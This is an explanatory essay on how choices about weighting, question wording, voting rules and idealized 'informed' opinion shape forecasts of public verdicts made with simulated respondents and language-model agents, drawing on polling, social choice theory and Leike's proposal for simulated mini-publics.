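Matching the sample's sex, age, race, education and region to any past electorate helped Kamala Harris, partly because the sample had too few women. Adjusting for party produced the biggest shifts. Even after demographic weighting, 40 percent of the sample were Democrats and 31 percent Republicans. Pew's benchmark had 33 percent Democrats and 32 percent Republicans, while Gallup's had 28 and 31. The choice between these two respected sources moved the lead by 3 points, and the choice of whether to adjust for party at all moved it by 5 to 8.

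Before the election, nobody could tell whether a Democratic surplus in the sample meant that Democrats were keener to answer surveys, in which case the pollster should remove it, or keener to vote, in which case the pollster should keep it.

Trump won the national popular vote by about 1.5 points. Every version in the table had Harris ahead, so the actual result fell outside the wide range that defensible choices produced. Josh Clinton had already described one way this can happen. Pollsters who weight a survey assume that the people in a group who respond think like those who don't. The independents in his survey split 51 to 49 for Harris. If Trump-leaning independents avoid polls, giving more weight to the independents who respond makes the estimate less accurate, even when it gets the number of independents right.

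### Weighting answers that are also predictions

Those pollsters were reweighting real answers, but a verdict forecast weights predicted ones, so the error in its total is the weighted average of the errors in its predictions for each group.

Errors can also make weights look more important than they are. On a Pew Research Center question about billionaires, the twins' answers put disapproval at 86 percent among Democrats and 9 percent among Republicans, when the real figures were 45 and 14. If a builder changes the weights from equal to 60 percent for Democrats and 40 percent for Republicans, the share of real people who think billionaires are bad rises from 29.5 to 32.6 percent, a minority both times. Among the twins, it rises from 47.5 to 55.2 percent, becoming a majority. The weights appear to decide the question only because the model exaggerated the difference between the parties. A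 model that made the parties too similar would hide the effect of weights that really did matter.

Giving less weight to the groups that a model predicts badly could well reduce the error, but people in those groups would then have less say because of the model's shortcomings. Sun and colleagues measured the mismatch between the spread of simulated and real answers to ten questions, with 0 meaning the spreads were identical. The average mismatch was 0.25 for white respondents and 0.63 for Black respondents, the worst of the 23 groups they tested. Pew's twins were also less accurate than average for Black adults, but they did worse on Republicans than on Democrats, while GPT-3.5 did the reverse.

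Simulation also removes the original reason for weighting, because simulated respondents never refuse to answer. The builder decides how many of each kind to create. Sun and colleagues generated theirs by drawing eight traits at random, each in the proportions found in the survey, so the sample already matched the survey on each trait. But they drew the traits separately, so a simulated conservative was as likely to be a Democrat as a simulated liberal was. Such a forecast can come without explicit weights, and the body that commissioned it might wrongly conclude that nobody had chosen how much each group counts.

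### Letting participants set the weights

One alternative is to ask the people involved. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues did this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit. Shops and other donors offer it surplus food, its staff choose an organization to receive each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. The researchers wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, which had to weigh the length of the drive against the recipients' need.

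The project resembles a verdict forecast because it used models of people to cast votes. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose one from each pair, and the researchers trained a model of that participant on the choices. Some participants also wrote their own scoring rules, which they could use instead of the trained model if they thought the rules represented them better. For every donation, each participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings.

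The researchers asked participants whether every group should have equal influence. All but one thought influence should depend on a group's role. The weights below are the averages of what they proposed. The researchers divided each group's votes evenly among its members to get the last column.

| Group | Weight the participants chose | Participants' models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
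| 412 Food Rescue staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organizations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 people who gave their views put the staff first, because the staff run the operation and know the most about it. Fourteen put the donors last or joint last, and the donors agreed, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. The people who lost influence had therefore helped to choose the weights. People would probably not have accepted a builder giving one person eight times the influence of another without asking.

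At least one participant disliked the consequences of the weights. Travel time and how recently an organization had received food counted for more in the staff's models, while the other groups considered factors such as poverty more evenly. A volunteer who cared most about poverty, income and access to food said that seeing the staff's priorities lowered her trust in the organization, although she still considered the algorithm fair.

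In a test on past donations, the algorithm spread food more evenly than the staff had, without lengthening the drives. Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm with the staff's decisions and with random allocation, but not with the same models under equal weights, so the test doesn't show whether the chosen weights helped.

The people who eat the food had no vote, and staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them. The researchers explained that the clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them, and that 412 Food Rescue did not have their contact details for privacy reasons. These are reasonable grounds for a first trial, and the researchers planned to include clients later. But somebody else chose the participants before they set the weights, which is Baum's point about choosing an electorate.

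Participants at 412 Food Rescue mostly gave more influence to people who knew the operation. Meg Young, who studies participation in technology governance, argues that AI is more valuable when the communities it affects direct it, which would presumably give more influence to the clients. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) raises a third possibility for AI systems assembled from many contributors' models: weighting decisions by how much each contributor added.

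### Two more sets of weights for the invented country

Suppose the builder of the invented forecast replaces population shares with each group's share of likely voters. If turnout is 72 percent in group A, 56 percent in B and 36 percent in C, A's weight rises to 60 percent, while B gets 28 and C gets 12. The builder could instead weight the groups by how strongly the technology would affect them. If group C contains most of the people who would use it or bear its risks, the weights might be 30 percent for A, 30 for B and 40 for C.

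| Invented country | Group A (60% support) | Group B (40% support) | Group C (35% support) | Total support | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every adult | 50% | 30% | 20% | 49.0% | Ban |
| Likely voters | 60% | 28% | 12% | 51.4% | Permit |
| How strongly people are affected | 30% | 30% | 40% | 44.0% | Ban |

The predicted opinions are the same in all three rows.

Likely-voter weights involve a political choice, even though they look like the most technical option. This government has not scheduled a vote, so using them means deciding that people who probably wouldn't vote should have less say over a law that will bind them too.

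Weighting people by how strongly they are affected has its own problem, since someone has to define what it means to be affected. Counting only the patients who would use the technology gives different weights from also counting their relatives, or people who object to it on religious grounds. An adult in group C counts for half as much as an adult in group A under the likely-voter weights, but more than three times as much under the weights for how strongly people are affected.

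## Choosing the options and the voting rule

A model builder can change the predicted decision by asking a different question, offering different options or applying a different voting rule to the same answers, even if who counts and how much weight each person gets stay fixed.

### Questions and lists of options

In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu objected to pollsters' assumptions that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have the same value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

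Bourdieu's evidence on the third came from the files of French polling institutes. They had asked more than 200 questions about education since the protests of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 between 1960 and 1963. They often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, and very rarely whether the curriculum should change. Bourdieu concluded that pollsters mostly ask what people in power want to know. The same worry applies to verdict forecasts, because the body that commissions a forecast usually decides what to ask.

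The choice of question can also change how a group appears. In Bourdieu's surveys, support for "non-repressive education" rose with social class, while support for teachers' strikes fell. A builder could make working-class people look conservative by asking about education, or radical by asking about strikes, even if every prediction were correct.

Bourdieu criticized pollsters for leaving out answers that many people would have chosen, and for offering the same answer twice in different words, which he thought improved its chances. The effect of repeating an answer depends on the voting rule. If the option with the most first choices wins, two versions of one policy can split its supporters and let a less popular policy win.

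Bourdieu's title, *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, overstates his argument, since he accepted that careful polls are useful. Vyalykh (2021), in *And Yet It Does Exist!*, disputes the charge that public opinion is artificial and partisan. But Bourdieu's point about questions still holds, because a correct forecast of the answer to one question doesn't reveal how people would have answered a question that nobody asked.

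The order of the options can change a language model's choice. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, had models choose between two policy proposals as a particular Brazilian voter would. Without further training, the models always chose whichever proposal came first. After training on real people's choices, some models still chose the same proposal in both orders less than 70 percent of the time. These were older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A builder can detect the problem by asking each question twice, with the options swapped, but then needs a rule for counting simulated voters whose two answers differ.

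### "Not sure" and the default

Forcing a model to choose also hides uncertainty. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues note in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that multiple-choice questions make language models look more opinionated than they are in ordinary use, because the format leaves no room for a balanced reply. Pew's digital twins rarely answered "not sure" even when that was an option, so a builder may never notice that some of the real public has no view.

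Bourdieu gave an example of what happens to such people in a poll. Asked whether they favour the government, 20 percent say yes, 50 percent say no and 30 percent don't reply. If the pollster leaves out those who didn't reply, opposition rises from 50 to 71 percent. If the government had to resign whenever more than half of the public opposed it, it would stay in office if the pollster counted everyone, but fall if the pollster counted only those who answered.

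Leaving out non-replies, as elections leave out blank ballots, gives men and educated people more influence, although nobody has assigned them a larger weight. Bourdieu found that women were less likely than men to answer, and that the gap grew as questions became more political. Less educated people more often gave no answer to questions that required knowledge.

The imaginary resignation rule also has a default: if no proposal gets enough support, the government stays. Counting undecided people in the total makes it harder for any proposal to pass and so favours the default, which is usually the existing law. This can be defended on the grounds that undecided people have not asked for a change, although they haven't endorsed the existing law either.

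### Five winners from the same 55 rankings

With more than two options, the voting rule can matter as much as the list of options. Suppose 55 people rank five options. The letters here stand for these options, not for the groups in the invented country.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A | D | E | C | B |
| 12 | B | E | D | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | E | D | A |
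| 9 | D | C | E | B | A |
| 4 | E | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | E | C | D | B | A |

Five common aggregation rules produce five different winners.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: the most first choices wins | A 18, B 12, C 10, D 9, E 6 | A |
| Runoff between the top two | B 37, A 18 | B |
| Repeated elimination of the last-placed option | C 37, A 18 in the final round | C |
| Borda scoring: 4 points for a first place, then 3, 2, 1 and 0 | D 136, E 134, C 107, B 101, A 72 | D |
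| Pairwise majority: the winner must beat every other option one to one | E beats A 37–18, B 33–22, C 36–19 and D 28–27 | E |

The elimination rule takes several rounds:

1. E has the fewest first choices and drops out. Four of its voters move to B and two to C, which leaves A with 18, B with 16, C with 12 and D with 9.
2. D drops out, and all nine of its voters move to C, which now has 21.
3. B is last with 16 and drops out. All of its voters prefer C to A, so C wins by 37 to 18.

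Each rule has a sensible defence. Plurality is simple, and the model only has to predict first choices. A runoff ensures the winner can beat at least one serious rival. Elimination lets people support an unpopular favourite without wasting their vote. Borda scoring rewards options that many people find acceptable, and pairwise majority picks the one option that no rival can beat.

The rules also have obvious weaknesses. A wins under plurality although 37 of the 55 voters rank it last, and E wins under pairwise majority although only six people rank it first. No survey could show which rule is correct, so the choice is political. But the disagreement between pairwise majority and Borda also depends on a narrow margin. E beats D by a single vote, and if one of the 12 voters in the second row swapped those two options, D would win under both rules.

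The list of options also affects the result. If the builder leaves out C and everyone ranks the other four as before, the winner changes under both plurality and Borda scoring, even though C would have won under neither. C's ten voters now put B first, so B wins under plurality by 22 to A's 18. Under Borda scoring, with 3 points for first place, E beats D by 98 to 93.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

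The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no rule can avoid every problem of this kind. His theorem is about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. It proves that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever combination of rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
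- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Borda scoring breaks the third condition, because the order of D and E depends on where people place C. Pairwise majority breaks the first, because it can produce a cycle, as it did with the three voters in Baum's argument. A builder who wants a collective ranking that works in every case must therefore give up at least one of the conditions, and can't claim that the choice of rule follows from the mathematics alone.

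Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions for every possible set of rankings, but there are still plenty of cases in which sensible rules agree. The theorem doesn't imply, as people sometimes think, that collective decisions are meaningless or that every rule is as good as any other. If the options lie on a single scale, such as low to high taxes, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite, pairwise majority doesn't produce cycles. With only two options, simple majority meets all the conditions, so the theorem has no bearing on the invented choice between permitting and banning unless the government adds a third option, such as permitting the technology only for medical reasons.

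The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings. A rule based on how strongly people feel can avoid the theorem's result, but the builder then has to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

### Averaging 1.3 million moral judgments

An early system that predicted votes seemed to make the choice of voting rule unnecessary. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used about 18.3 million choices made by 1.3 million people on the website Moral Machine. The site shows visitors two possible accidents at a time, each involving a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, and they choose which group of people or animals the car should spare.

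1. The researchers collected each person's choices, about 14 on average.
2. They trained a separate model of each voter. It assigns a weight to every feature of an accident, such as the number of children or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. If *x* and *z* are lists of the features of two outcomes and *β* is the voter's list of weights, the probability that the voter prefers *x* is Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*)). The dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the results, and Φ is a standard curve that turns the sum into a probability.
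3. They averaged all the lists of weights to get a single model of society.
4. In a new emergency, the system scores the available outcomes with the average weights and applies a voting rule to the preferences that the model predicts.

The third step saves time, since a car can't consult a million models in a split second. It also makes the fourth step easy. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, with this kind of model, the option with the highest average score wins under plurality, Borda scoring and every other rule that meets two mild conditions: the rule treats all options alike, and moving an option up in people's rankings never hurts its chances. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the method to the case where "better" means preferred by a majority, and found that the same option wins.

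This is consistent with the example of the 55 voters. After averaging, the model treats the public as many slightly erratic copies of one person. The option this person likes best is the most likely to come first in a ranking and the least likely to come last, so the rules agree. The 55 voters are divided, with A coming first most often and also last most often, a pattern that copies of one average person can't produce.

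The voting rules agree because the researchers had already applied another aggregation rule, averaging, before the vote. Averaging removed the divisions that would have led the rules to different results.

The effect of averaging on minorities depends on the size of their weights. Suppose 60 percent of voters favour sparing pedestrians over passengers with a weight of 1, and 40 percent favour passengers with the same weight. The average is 0.2 in favour of pedestrians, so the minority loses every case decided by this feature. If the minority's weight were 2, the average would be 0.2 in favour of passengers, and the majority would lose those cases. A large weight in this model means that a person's choices are very predictable, so people who answer consistently affect the average more than people who waver, which few of the site's visitors would have expected.

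In the first example, a majority vote on each case would also leave the 40 percent with nothing. But averaging erases the record that the public was split, so someone who has only the average model can't later check whether every region agreed or apply a rule that protects a minority.

Noothigattu and colleagues compared the shortcut with Borda scoring based on the separate voter models. The two methods picked the same winner in 98.2 percent of 3,000 test cases with two options, and in 95.1 percent with ten options. This is good evidence that averaging usually picks the same winner as Borda scoring on Moral Machine's dilemmas. It doesn't show how the average model compares with other rules, or whether the same people lose when the results differ.

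The researchers acknowledged that visitors to the site may know little about the dilemmas or answer carelessly, but argued that much of this noise cancels out when the system averages across people. That is plausible for careless answers, but averaging would not remove a misunderstanding that most visitors share. The researchers also conceded that 14 choices may be too few to model a person accurately, and pointed to later work that improved predictions by sharing information across the voter models. They also accepted that people may object to letting gender or profession decide who lives.

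Their main defence was that philosophers have not agreed on the right principles, and a car with failed brakes must still do something. They intended the system only for cases in which every technical solution has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do, and they hoped to add ethical principles as people agreed on them. This is a reasonable defence of having some fallback, but it isn't a reason to choose averaging rather than another way of combining the same voters.

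Noothigattu and colleagues also suggested replacing the single average with a small number of models, which could keep the views of large minorities from being averaged away. But their proof would no longer apply, so the designers would have to choose a voting rule after all.

### Predicting policy choices in Brazil

Later researchers used language models to predict how people would vote on actual policies. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis concerns augmented democracy, the idea that each citizen could have a software agent that helps them vote on many separate policies or votes on their behalf. Its first chapter, based on a 2024 article, uses data from a website where 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from a set of 67 from Brazil's 2022 presidential election.

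Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on half of the volunteers and had them predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education, location and political leaning. Llama 2 was right 76.7 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon were right between 69.3 and 70.4 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. In most comparisons, the models were also more accurate than the assumption that everyone prefers their own side's proposals. When left-wing volunteers chose one of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's proposals over one from outside his programme, that assumption was right 71 percent of the time, compared with at least 80 percent for every model.

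These encouraging scores don't measure how often a forecast would get the winner right. Suppose 52 percent of people prefer one policy to another, and a model correctly predicts the choices of 70 percent of them and 80 percent of everyone else. The model is correct for about three quarters of people, yet it predicts only 46 percent support for the majority's policy. If it were equally accurate about both sides, the predicted result would move closer to a tie, but the majority's policy would still win. Unequal accuracy is a realistic concern because all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and graduates better than people without a degree.

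The models were more useful for ranking all the proposals. The choices of a random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in the proposals' popularity among all 267. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75 percent. The benefit shrank as the sample of real people grew. These results concern the opinions of the 267 volunteers, who leaned liberal, rather than those of Brazilians as a whole.

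Ranking the proposals also required an aggregation rule. Gudiño-Rosero ranked them by win rate, the share of its comparisons that a proposal won, which works much like Borda scoring. If the 55 voters compared every pair of options, D would win 136 of its 220 comparisons, or 61.8 percent, and E would win 60.9 percent. D would therefore come first, even though a majority prefers E to D.

The volunteers' data can't show how well the models handle longer lists. Gudiño-Rosero used only pairs of proposals because earlier research had found that language models struggle to predict choices among three or more, which is when the choice of voting rule starts to matter.

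### Simulated referendums in Chicago and Houston

Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, compared voting rules in a simulated Chicago referendum on 27 policies. The policies were every combination of three bus fares, three sales tax rates and three fees for drivers. One AI agent represented each of the city's 77 community areas. The agents' instructions were to consider disposable income, money left for non-essentials and access to daily destinations. That list left out air pollution, which some real voters would presumably care about.

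The researchers tried three voting rules, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for the agents. Under the first, agents ranked five policies, and the researchers repeatedly eliminated the last-placed policy until one had a majority. Under the second, agents approved exactly five policies, and under the third, they approved as many as they liked. The same policy won under all three rules, combining a 1 percent sales tax, a $0.75 fare and a $0.50 driver fee.

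The choice of language model made more difference than the voting rule. In ten rounds of ranked voting, GPT-4o's agents chose that policy every time. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it four times, and the other six times they chose a policy that differed only in halving the sales tax. When the researchers gave the agents local statistics, no policy won with both models. In Houston, GPT-4o's agents preferred the lower sales tax and a driver fee of $1 in all ten rounds.

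Unlike the example of the 55 voters, this one shows that changing the rule can leave the outcome unchanged. But Yan and colleagues compared the rules in only one round and only with GPT-4o, whose agents largely agreed with each other. On a measure of how widely votes spread, from 0 (all votes for one policy) to 4.75 (an even spread over all 27), GPT-4o's agents scored 2.7 and Claude's 4.0. Different rules are more likely to pick the same winner when voters are alike, and language models tend to make simulated people too alike. A builder who tests several rules on such voters could wrongly conclude that the rule doesn't matter for the real public.

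The researchers did not compare the simulated votes with real ones, so nobody can tell which language model came closer to what Chicago's residents would choose.

### Three rules for the invented country

In the invented country, the second data source raised predicted support for permitting the technology to 51.0 percent. Whether that is enough for approval depends on the voting rule.

| Rule for permitting the technology | Predicted support | Result |
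|---|---|---|
| More than half of all adults | 51.0% | Passes |
| At least three fifths of all adults | 51.0% | Fails |
| More than half in every group | A 60%, B 40%, C 45% | Fails |

A three-fifths rule guards against adopting a policy because of a small prediction error or a brief change of mood. Support in group A would have to reach 78 percent to meet that threshold if the other two groups stayed the same. Requiring a majority in every group stops group A from outvoting the others, but it gives each group a veto and makes the result depend on how the builder divided the population. If the builder had grouped the same adults by age and found 51 percent support in every age group, the proposal would pass.

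If the government instead asks whether to ban the technology, predicted support is 49.0 percent overall and 40 percent in group A, so a ban fails under all three rules. Under the two stricter rules, neither proposal passes, so the default applies. The technology stays illegal if an existing law prohibits it, and stays legal if no law mentions it, as is common for new technologies.

How the builder treats undecided people could matter even under simple majority. Suppose 3 percent of adults in this invented country have no opinion, and the model counted all of them as supporters. Real support is then 48.0 percent, with 49.0 percent opposed. If the builder leaves out the undecided, 50.5 percent of the rest want a ban and the ban wins. If the builder includes them in the total, neither side has more than half and the default decides.

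## Specifying what people would decide if better informed

People with no opinion on a new technology might form one if somebody explained it to them, and people with an opinion might change theirs. A model builder can therefore try to predict what everyone would think after learning more, an approach called idealization, instead of counting the undecided or leaving them out.

The case for predicting what people would decide if better informed is strongest when a question is new. Most people in the invented country have probably never thought about the reproductive technology, so a forecast of their current views would mostly capture first reactions to its name. According to a research brief by the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026), stated preferences can be a poor guide to people's well-being because people may be misinformed or may have adapted their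 wishes to what they think they can get. For example, a couple who could never have afforded fertility treatment may say they don't want it.

Misinformation is easier to correct than an adapted preference, because to undo an adapted preference the builder has to guess what the couple would want if they had lived a different life.

### What "better informed" leaves open

Before predicting an informed opinion, the builder has to decide which facts and arguments the simulated people receive, who discusses the question with whom and for how long, which mistaken beliefs to correct, and when to stop.

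Two accurate briefings can present different facts, because no briefing has room for all of them. One might begin with the children whom a technology has helped people to have, and another with the attempts that failed. Arguments also have to be selected, and a debate requires a further choice about who hears which ones. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes online debates with tens of thousands of participants, where nobody can read every contribution, so an algorithm has to choose what to display. Some platforms show everyone the same ranking, while others show different contributions to different people. A simulated debate also needs a rule for choosing which contributions each participant receives, preferably one that an outsider can audit.

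The make-up of the groups matters because people who discuss a question only with those who agree with them tend to become more extreme, while members of mixed groups can move closer together. The builder also has to separate beliefs that can be factually wrong, such as that a treatment fails nine times in ten, from moral disagreements, such as whether it is wrong to interfere with conception. Even among factual errors, correcting exaggerated fears but not exaggerated hopes would push opinion in one direction.

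Opinion may also move back and forth. If support rises to 52 percent after a briefing and falls to 48 percent after a discussion, the predicted decision depends on whether the model's builder ends the process before or after the discussion.

Simulated people may not start from the public's level of knowledge. Pew's digital twins showed far more knowledge than their human counterparts, so a briefing might change their answers less than it would change real people's.

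### Setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum

Political scientists tried to predict informed opinion long before language models existed. In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Larry Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had all been fully informed. Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy questions in a 1998 article and in his book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). The method uses an ordinary survey and doesn't require teaching the respondents anything.

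1. The researcher measures how much each respondent knows about politics. Most researchers use factual questions, such as which party controls the House of Representatives. Bartels used the interviewer's rating of how well informed the respondent seemed.
2. The researcher records traits such as age, income, education, race, sex, religion and region.
3. The researcher fits a regression, an equation that estimates how opinion varies with knowledge and with the traits.
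4. The researcher sets everyone's knowledge to the maximum, leaves their traits as they were, and uses the equation to predict each person's opinion again.
5. The difference between the average of these predictions and the average of the real answers is the estimated effect of information on the public as a whole.

With a single trait, a simple version of the equation is:

support = *a* + *bK* + *cT* + *dKT*

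*K* is a person's knowledge, from 0 to 1, and *T* is 1 for people who have the trait and 0 for everyone else. The regression estimates the other four numbers. The last term allows the effect of knowledge to differ between people with and without the trait. Bartels' version does this for every trait by estimating one set of effects for fully informed people and another for completely uninformed people, and treating everyone else as a mixture of the two. It also uses a curve that keeps each predicted probability between 0 and 1.

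In a made-up population, half the people live in towns (*T* = 0) and half in the countryside (*T* = 1), and the regression gives 0.60 − 0.10*K* − 0.30*T* + 0.40*KT*.

| Made-up population | Average knowledge | Support now | Predicted support at full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 0.6 | 54% | 50% |
| Countryside | 0.4 | 42% | 60% |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 48% | 55% |

Information raises overall support from a minority to a majority, although it lowers support in the towns. Without the last term, the equation would have shifted everyone's predicted support in the same direction.

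Bartels tested two reasons for thinking that voters' ignorance does little harm. Voters might use shortcuts, such as party labels, to reach the choice they would have made with full information. If not, their mistakes might cancel out across millions of votes. The data contradicted both ideas. Bartels recalls in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Irrational Electorate* that actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips.

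Voters' mistakes cancel out only if about as many help one candidate as the other. Bartels suggested that poorly informed voters lean towards the incumbent because they hesitate to support somebody unfamiliar.

Althaus used American surveys from 1988 and 1992, which had more than forty policy questions in total, and found shifts in both political directions. In *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes a summary by the political scientist Robert Erikson, who was not convinced by Althaus' results. According to the summary, the informed public favoured free markets more and government services less, but also favoured taxation more. This combination isn't contradictory, though Erikson thought it odd. Someone who learns about the public debt might well want to spend less and tax more.

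The size of the shift depends on the model. When other researchers extended Bartels' method to include turnout, they found that more knowledge would mainly make people more likely to vote and strengthen their existing leanings. Few people would change sides, and most of those changes would cancel out.

### The objection that knowledgeable people are different

The method assumes that if an uninformed person learned more, they would think like an informed person with the same recorded traits. But informed people may differ from uninformed people in ways the survey didn't record.

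Suppose that knowledge has no effect on support for a policy, and that 70 percent of people who trust scientists support it, compared with 30 percent of everyone else. Half the population is knowledgeable, and 80 percent of that half trusts scientists, compared with 40 percent of the other half. Support is then 62 percent among knowledgeable people, 46 percent among the rest and 54 percent overall. A researcher who didn't ask about trust would predict that informing everyone raises support to 62 percent, when it would actually stay at 54 percent.

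Pierce (2015), in *Why the views of 'political experts' may be just as biased*, argues that partisanship, emotion and confirmation bias shape politically knowledgeable people's judgments as much as anyone else's. In the underlying research, Pierce repeated Bartels' analysis with surveys from 1992 to 2008 and concluded that the predicted shifts probably come from the psychology of informed people rather than their information.

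As one check, he replaced political knowledge with the number of adults in the respondent's household, which should have little to do with how anyone votes. By the statistical test Bartels used, the number of adults made a significant difference in three of the five elections. Passing that test is therefore weak evidence that information affects votes, although the check doesn't show that information has no effect.

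Researchers can reply that they already account for many differences between people. Pierce's version included twenty demographic variables. Such controls help with traits the survey covers, but age and income are poor substitutes for something like trust in scientists.

Another reply is that learning may change people's values. If reading about science makes people trust scientists, then a researcher who holds trust constant removes part of the effect they wanted to measure. Pierce thinks that values usually come first and that people interpret new information to fit them, but he admits that the question needs much more research. He also changed people's values in the model instead of their knowledge. The margins of error around the two sets of predictions overlapped in nine of twelve comparisons, which is consistent with his view, but overlapping margins can hide real differences.

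An experiment avoids this problem by assigning information at random. *Political polarization, wage inequality and preferences for redistribution* (2025) compared people who received information with a control group. Most respondents did not change their minds, but on the far right, support for a tax increase to fund education for children from low-income households rose by 15.6 percentage points, from about 26 to 42 percent. On several measures, the information nearly closed the gap between far-right and left-wing respondents.

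This effect was unusually large. A 2024 meta-study by Marino and colleagues found that providing information about inequality had no effect in 63 percent of cases. Both findings are evidence against building a model on the assumption that a briefing moves every group by a similar amount.

Researchers can randomly assign people to read a short message, but not to follow the news for twenty years. Bartels and Althaus were asking about the larger differences in knowledge that build up over such a period, so a small effect in an experiment doesn't prove them wrong.

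The objection also applies to language models. If a builder tells a model to answer as a well-informed farmer, the model probably relies on what such farmers have written. It may copy their confidence and party loyalty along with their knowledge.

### Measuring change in a deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what a public would think after learning about a question and discussing it. Organizers survey a random sample and invite its members to a meeting, usually over a weekend. Participants read a briefing that people on different sides have checked, discuss it in small groups with a moderator, and question experts and politicians. They then retake the survey.

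In 1994, a national sample in Britain met in this way to discuss crime. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Roger Jowell reported in *Considered Opinions* (2002) that the participants learned about the subject and changed some of their views. For example, they became more doubtful that prison reduces crime. Shifts in opinion tended to go with gains in policy knowledge.

This is better evidence than a regression because it compares the same people at different times. Somebody who distrusted scientists on Friday probably still did on Sunday, so that distrust can't explain a change of opinion in between. A control group that doesn't attend can show how much opinions changed for other reasons, such as a news story.

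But participants receive the briefing, the speakers, the discussion and an unusual amount of attention all at once, so the total change doesn't show which part caused it. The organizers also make every choice that a model's builder would have to make. Their advantage is that advocates can object to the briefing beforehand and participants can ask about whatever it left out. A simulated person can ask questions too, but only ones the model generates.

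Deliberative polls are also hard to scale up. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes a conflict among broad participation, serious discussion and political equality. A weekend meeting gives a few hundred people a serious discussion but leaves out everyone else. This is part of why simulating the people left out is attractive.

### Leike's simulated mini-publics

A mini-public, such as a deliberative poll, is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study and discuss a question before giving a view. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Jan Leike (2023), who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, suggested training language models on recordings of mini-publics to predict what such groups would decide about new questions.

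Leike's starting point was that chatbots constantly raise questions about values, such as what they should tell a user who asks about abortion. Technology companies mostly settle these questions themselves. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, so nobody could convene one for each of millions of questions. Leike estimated that, at 2023 prices, one dollar would pay to simulate a deliberation that would take people tens of hours.

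The proposal has four steps:

1. The builder collects questions about values, starting with difficult or controversial requests to a chatbot.
2. Paid participants from varied backgrounds discuss these questions with help from AI assistants while the builder records them. Each participant also writes one or two pages about their upbringing, politics, moral convictions and formative experiences. Leike thought demographic facts alone would be a poor guide, since people with the same demographics often disagree.
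3. The builder trains a language model to imitate each participant, given that participant's background.
4. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds hold a discussion, and the builder combines their conclusions into one answer.

Leike proposed that an AI system write the briefing in the style of a Wikipedia article, covering several perspectives and any scientific uncertainty. He acknowledged that Wikipedia isn't perfectly neutral. He thought AI should do as much of the research as possible, while people supply the values.

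That division is hard to maintain, because summarizing a dispute requires judging which considerations matter. Whoever writes a briefing on the invented technology has to decide whether to give the religious objection a paragraph, a sentence or nothing. That choice affects the values participants then express, even if every sentence in the briefing is accurate.

For the last step, Leike considered letting the simulated people talk until they reach a compromise, having them rank the options, or using quadratic voting. Under quadratic voting, each person has a budget of credits and spends the square of the number of votes they cast on a question, so three votes use nine credits. A minority that cares a lot can therefore outvote a majority that cares little. Real voters might secretly trade their votes, but a builder can stop simulated voters from doing so.

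The builder could also make simulated people more willing to compromise than real people are. Leike noted that this would make them less faithful to the people they represent. The model would then predict what the public would decide if it were more agreeable, rather than what it would decide if it were better informed.

Leike acknowledged other weaknesses. Models may repeat stereotypes, and current ones were bad at simulating how people change their minds, which is a serious problem because the method is meant to predict those changes. The people who record the original discussions have far more influence on the results than anyone else. No person can be held responsible when a decision turns out badly.

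He suggested checking the simulations by asking participants how well the model represents them and by comparing its conclusions with those of real mini-publics. He considered the second check the closest to what matters but also the most expensive. It covers only questions that a real group has discussed.

The builder sets most of the conditions in this scheme by picking the questions, hiring the participants, designing the discussion and choosing how to combine the results. Leike's main safeguard is openness. Anyone could read the simulated debate, add a simulated participant with their own background, or change the settings and see whether the answer changes. These protections go well beyond what companies offered when he wrote. But a reader who finds that another setting gives a different answer cannot make the builder adopt it.

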